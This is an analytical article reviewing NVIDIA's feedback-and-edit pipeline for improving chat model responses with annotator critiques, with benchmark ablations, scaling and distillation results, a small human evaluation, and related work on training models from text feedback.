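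4. An edit model rewrites the response to follow those critiques.

The feedback and edit models both start from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers prepared three training sets for them.

| Training set | Original responses | What a model learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback demonstrations | 81,642 | To write critiques like an annotator's feedback |
| Edit demonstrations | 14,461 | To rewrite a response according to feedback |
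| Edit preferences | 3,274 | To tell a good edit from a bad one, or from no edit at all |

The edit demonstrations needed some cleaning because editors had not recorded which feedback they followed. They had summarized their changes, so the researchers had a language model compare each summary with the feedback, and removed any feedback the summary didn't address. They also showed the edit model the remaining feedback in every order, to teach it that the order doesn't matter.

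Supervised fine-tuning on annotators' justifications had made NVIDIA's reward models less accurate than training on verdicts alone. It suits the feedback model better, because that model's job is to write feedback. For the edit model, however, supervised fine-tuning encouraged copying. Human editors kept most of the original wording, so a model trained to predict the edited response word by word could get most words right by copying them. In about 30% of cases, the edit model returned the response unchanged, even when it was given critiques of clear faults.

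To stop the copying, the researchers trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on the edit preferences. Half of the preference pairs compared a good edit with the unchanged original, and the other half compared a good edit with an early human edit that had ignored the feedback. The researchers then used this reward model to train the edit model with REINFORCE, and the plain copying disappeared.

### What the critiques add

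The team first applied the system to Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, which is the REINFORCE model from HelpSteer2-Preference. They then removed or replaced parts of it.

| System | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |
| Feedback and edit models | 9.16 | 62.8 | 87.0 | 2,614 |
| The same, without reinforcement learning | 9.12 | 64.4 | 86.4 | 2,284 |
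| Edit model trained and used without feedback | 9.14 | 67.4 | 84.5 | 2,534 |
| Feedback model, with the chat model editing | 8.94 | 66.2 | 85.4 | 2,321 |
| Chat model critiquing and editing its own responses | 9.11 | 64.6 | 84.6 | 3,587 |

The full system gained 2 points on Arena Hard, where each score has a margin of error of about ±1.5 points. The third and fourth rows offer the fairest test of whether the written feedback matters, because both edit models learned from the same edits and neither had reinforcement learning. The version with feedback scored 1.9 points higher on Arena Hard and 3 points lower on AlpacaEval 2.

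Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback helps with difficult requests but not with simple ones. An answer about how the US states got their names may need only general polish, while a faulty program needs someone to find the fault. This is plausible, but both differences are a little under two standard errors if the scores are treated as independent, so chance could explain either. The comparison may also understate the value of the annotators' text, because the edit model without feedback learned from edits that people had made by following written feedback.

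The last two rows compare critiques from a model trained on annotators' feedback with the chat model's own. The chat model does the editing in both, so only the critiques differ. Using the trained model's critiques raised the Arena Hard score by 0.8 points and AlpacaEval 2 by 1.6, but lowered MT Bench by 0.17. These differences are too small to show that learning from thousands of annotators produced better critiques. The chat model's own critiques were four to five times as long, though, and often suggested adding detail. They made the edited responses 63% longer than the originals without raising the Arena Hard score, so longer responses don't always score higher.

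NVIDIA also prints critiques of a literature review on AI in patient care. One objection in the chat model's critique is that the review uses fictional citations, such as "Char, D. S., et al. (2018)". Char and colleagues did publish an article on the ethics of machine learning in medicine in 2018, so this objection may be wrong. The trained feedback model's critiques contain safer and vaguer points, such as that the review "is lengthy and could be more concise", and one of the three contains almost no suggestions. The researchers noticed this problem in other cases too, and estimated that only about two of the three critiques given to the edit model were useful.

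Weaker chat models gained far more from the system on Arena Hard. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rose from 62.4 to 74.8, and Google's Gemma-2-27B from 47.5 to 76.2. Gemma is smaller than the model that edited its responses, which could explain some of its gain. The edit model was trained from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and is the same size, so size can't explain Llama's gain. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama rose only from 35.0 to 36.9 and Gemma fell from 55.9 to 54.1, while their responses grew by 29% and 48%. Either the benchmark's simple prompts left little for the critiques to fix, as the researchers argue, or much of the Arena Hard gain reflects longer responses. Testing an edit model without feedback would have been useful here too, but the team did that only for the Nemotron model.

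The size of the feedback and edit models affects whether they improve responses. Versions with 8 billion parameters lowered the Arena Hard score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 18.3 to 15.8, while versions with 70 billion parameters raised it to 34.0.

### More drafts, critiques and edits

A developer can use more computation on each answer by producing several drafts, critiques or edits. In the simplest approach, best-of-16 sampling, the chat model writes 16 responses and a reward model picks one without editing it. Wang and colleagues compared this approach with scaling up each part of their system separately.

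| What the team increased from 2 to 16 | Arena Hard with 2 | Arena Hard with 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses, without editing | 86.4 | 88.5 |
| First drafts, each edited | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| Useful critiques per draft | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| Edits per set of critiques | 88.4 | 89.6 |

The third row shows most directly how much more text helps. To find useful critiques, the team generated up to 64 per draft and ranked them by how many words such as "however", "lack" and "improve" they contained. Increasing the number of useful critiques from two to 16 added 2 points, about as much as the same increase in plain responses.

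Combining eight drafts with 16 useful critiques each gave 91.0, compared with 88.5 for best-of-16 sampling. The researchers say the two methods use similar amounts of compute, since both generate about 16 times as many tokens as a single response. That figure seems to include eight drafts and eight edits but not the critiques. If the critiques are about as long as annotators' feedback, 64 for each of eight drafts come to more than 220,000 characters, several times the length of 16 responses. The 2.5-point gain therefore probably took much more compute than the comparison suggests.

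After these experiments, the team replaced the reward model that picks the final response with a newer one, which raised the score by 1.7 points to 92.7. In March 2025 this was the highest score on Arena Hard, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 92.3 and OpenAI's o1-preview at 90.4. The paper gives no best-of-16 score with the newer reward model, so the 92.7 can't be fairly compared with best-of-16 sampling. The gain shows how much the result depends on choosing well among finished responses, a choice made by a reward model trained on labels.

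### Training on the edited responses

Running three large models for every answer takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried distillation, training a model to produce the system's final responses directly. They generated responses to 22,644 prompts from the feedback data with the scaled-up system and fine-tuned three chat models on those responses.

| Model | Arena Hard before | Arena Hard after | AlpacaEval 2 before | AlpacaEval 2 after |
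|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.3 | 55.5 | 20.9 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 62.4 | 88.8 | 35.0 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct | 85.0 | 88.4 | 57.6 | 61.3 |

The first two gains are large, but much of the improvement may come from copying a stronger chat model. The first drafts came from the Nemotron model, which already scored 85.0, and fine-tuning on its unedited drafts could have produced a large gain too. The last row is more informative because that model learned from edited versions of its own responses. It gained 3.4 points on Arena Hard and 3.7 on AlpacaEval 2. Some of this gain could still come from picking the best of eight drafts rather than from the critiques. Either way, users get the benefit without waiting for any editing.

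### Fifty prompts judged by people

Wang and colleagues ran one small test with human judges. They randomly picked 50 General prompts that the project had not used before. For each prompt, three of NVIDIA's in-house annotators compared a single response from the Nemotron model with one from the full system, in random order. On six prompts, at least one annotator found both responses invalid. For the remaining 44, the researchers averaged the three scores and rounded to the nearest grade.

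| Full system compared with a single response | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Much better | 1 |
| Better | 2 |
| Slightly better | 13 |
| About the same | 21 |
| Slightly worse | 6 |
| Worse | 1 |

The system won 16 times and lost seven. The researchers call this effective, but the sample is too small to be sure. If the two kinds of response were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance in about 9% of tests with 23 decided prompts (a two-sided sign test). With the same proportions and twice as many decided prompts, that chance would be about 1%.

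Even a clear win would not have shown whether the critiques helped, because the full system also chose among several drafts. Comparing it with best-of-16 sampling would have separated the effect of the critiques from the effect of choosing among drafts. The prompts also all came from the General category, whereas more than half of Arena Hard is about coding, and NVIDIA believes critiques help most on hard technical requests.

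When annotators preferred the edited response, their main reasons were that it was more factual, more coherent and more concise. Since longer responses are the chief reason to doubt the benchmark scores, praise for conciseness suggests that at least some of the improvement is real. But nearly half the prompts ended in ties and most of the wins were slight, so a typical user might not notice much difference.

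### Training chat models directly on feedback

NVIDIA's system needs a critique each time it edits a response. Newer methods use text feedback during training so that the chat model can answer well without it. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that an ordinary preference label or a right-or-wrong reward carries only one bit of information about each response. They see text feedback as a compromise between these signals and complete example answers, which carry far more information but are costly to write.

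In their set-up, the model answers a prompt, receives feedback and answers again. They propose two ways to learn from this. Self-distillation trains the model to give its second answer straight away, from the prompt alone. If a first attempt at the oxygen list used capitals and was criticised for it, the model would learn to write the lower-case version from the start. Feedback modelling trains the model to predict the feedback, alongside its ordinary training.

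Self-distillation resembles Scheurer and colleagues' earlier fine-tuning on rewritten summaries, and feedback modelling resembles the extra term that Just and colleagues had already added to DPO. Self-distillation also resembles NVIDIA's earlier distillation, but it uses the model's own second attempts instead of a fixed set of responses edited by another model.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops rewards altogether. Its method, called a feedback-conditional policy, trains the model to produce a response when given the prompt and the feedback that response received. Poor responses are still useful, because the model learns what kind of response receives that criticism. A developer can then ask for a response that would receive praise. The paper compares this to image generators, which learn from mixed captions and can then draw combinations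 that no caption described. After training on existing data, the model improves further by writing new responses and receiving feedback on them.

HelpSteer3 already suits this use because it pairs responses with human feedback. The feedback begins with fixed phrases, and one of them, "The response is perfectly helpful," could serve as the request. But a model could learn to rely on the opening phrase and ignore the reasons after it. A developer could check for this by training one model on the full feedback and another on the opening phrases alone. If the two wrote equally good responses, the annotators' reasons would have added nothing. Training a third model on critiques from a language model would show whether people needed to write the feedback.

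### Where the scores stand now

NVIDIA's Arena Hard record has been beaten. Wizwand, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists a best win rate of 98.11 in an undated entry. The original benchmark compares models with a version of GPT-4 from early 2023, and with scores so close to 100, it can no longer separate the strongest models. The Nemotron model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference ranks fourth of 72 models in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* table, almost level with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models above and just below it are also from 2024.

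LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, warns against treating the two tests as equivalent. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* dismisses a claim about Chatbot Arena because the evidence came from Arena Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a model, with no human labels. The live leaderboards have since added much newer systems. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), additions in October 2026 included Claude Haiku 5.5, Kimi K3.1 Pro and a model from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 family, and some leaderboards now test web development and work as an agent.
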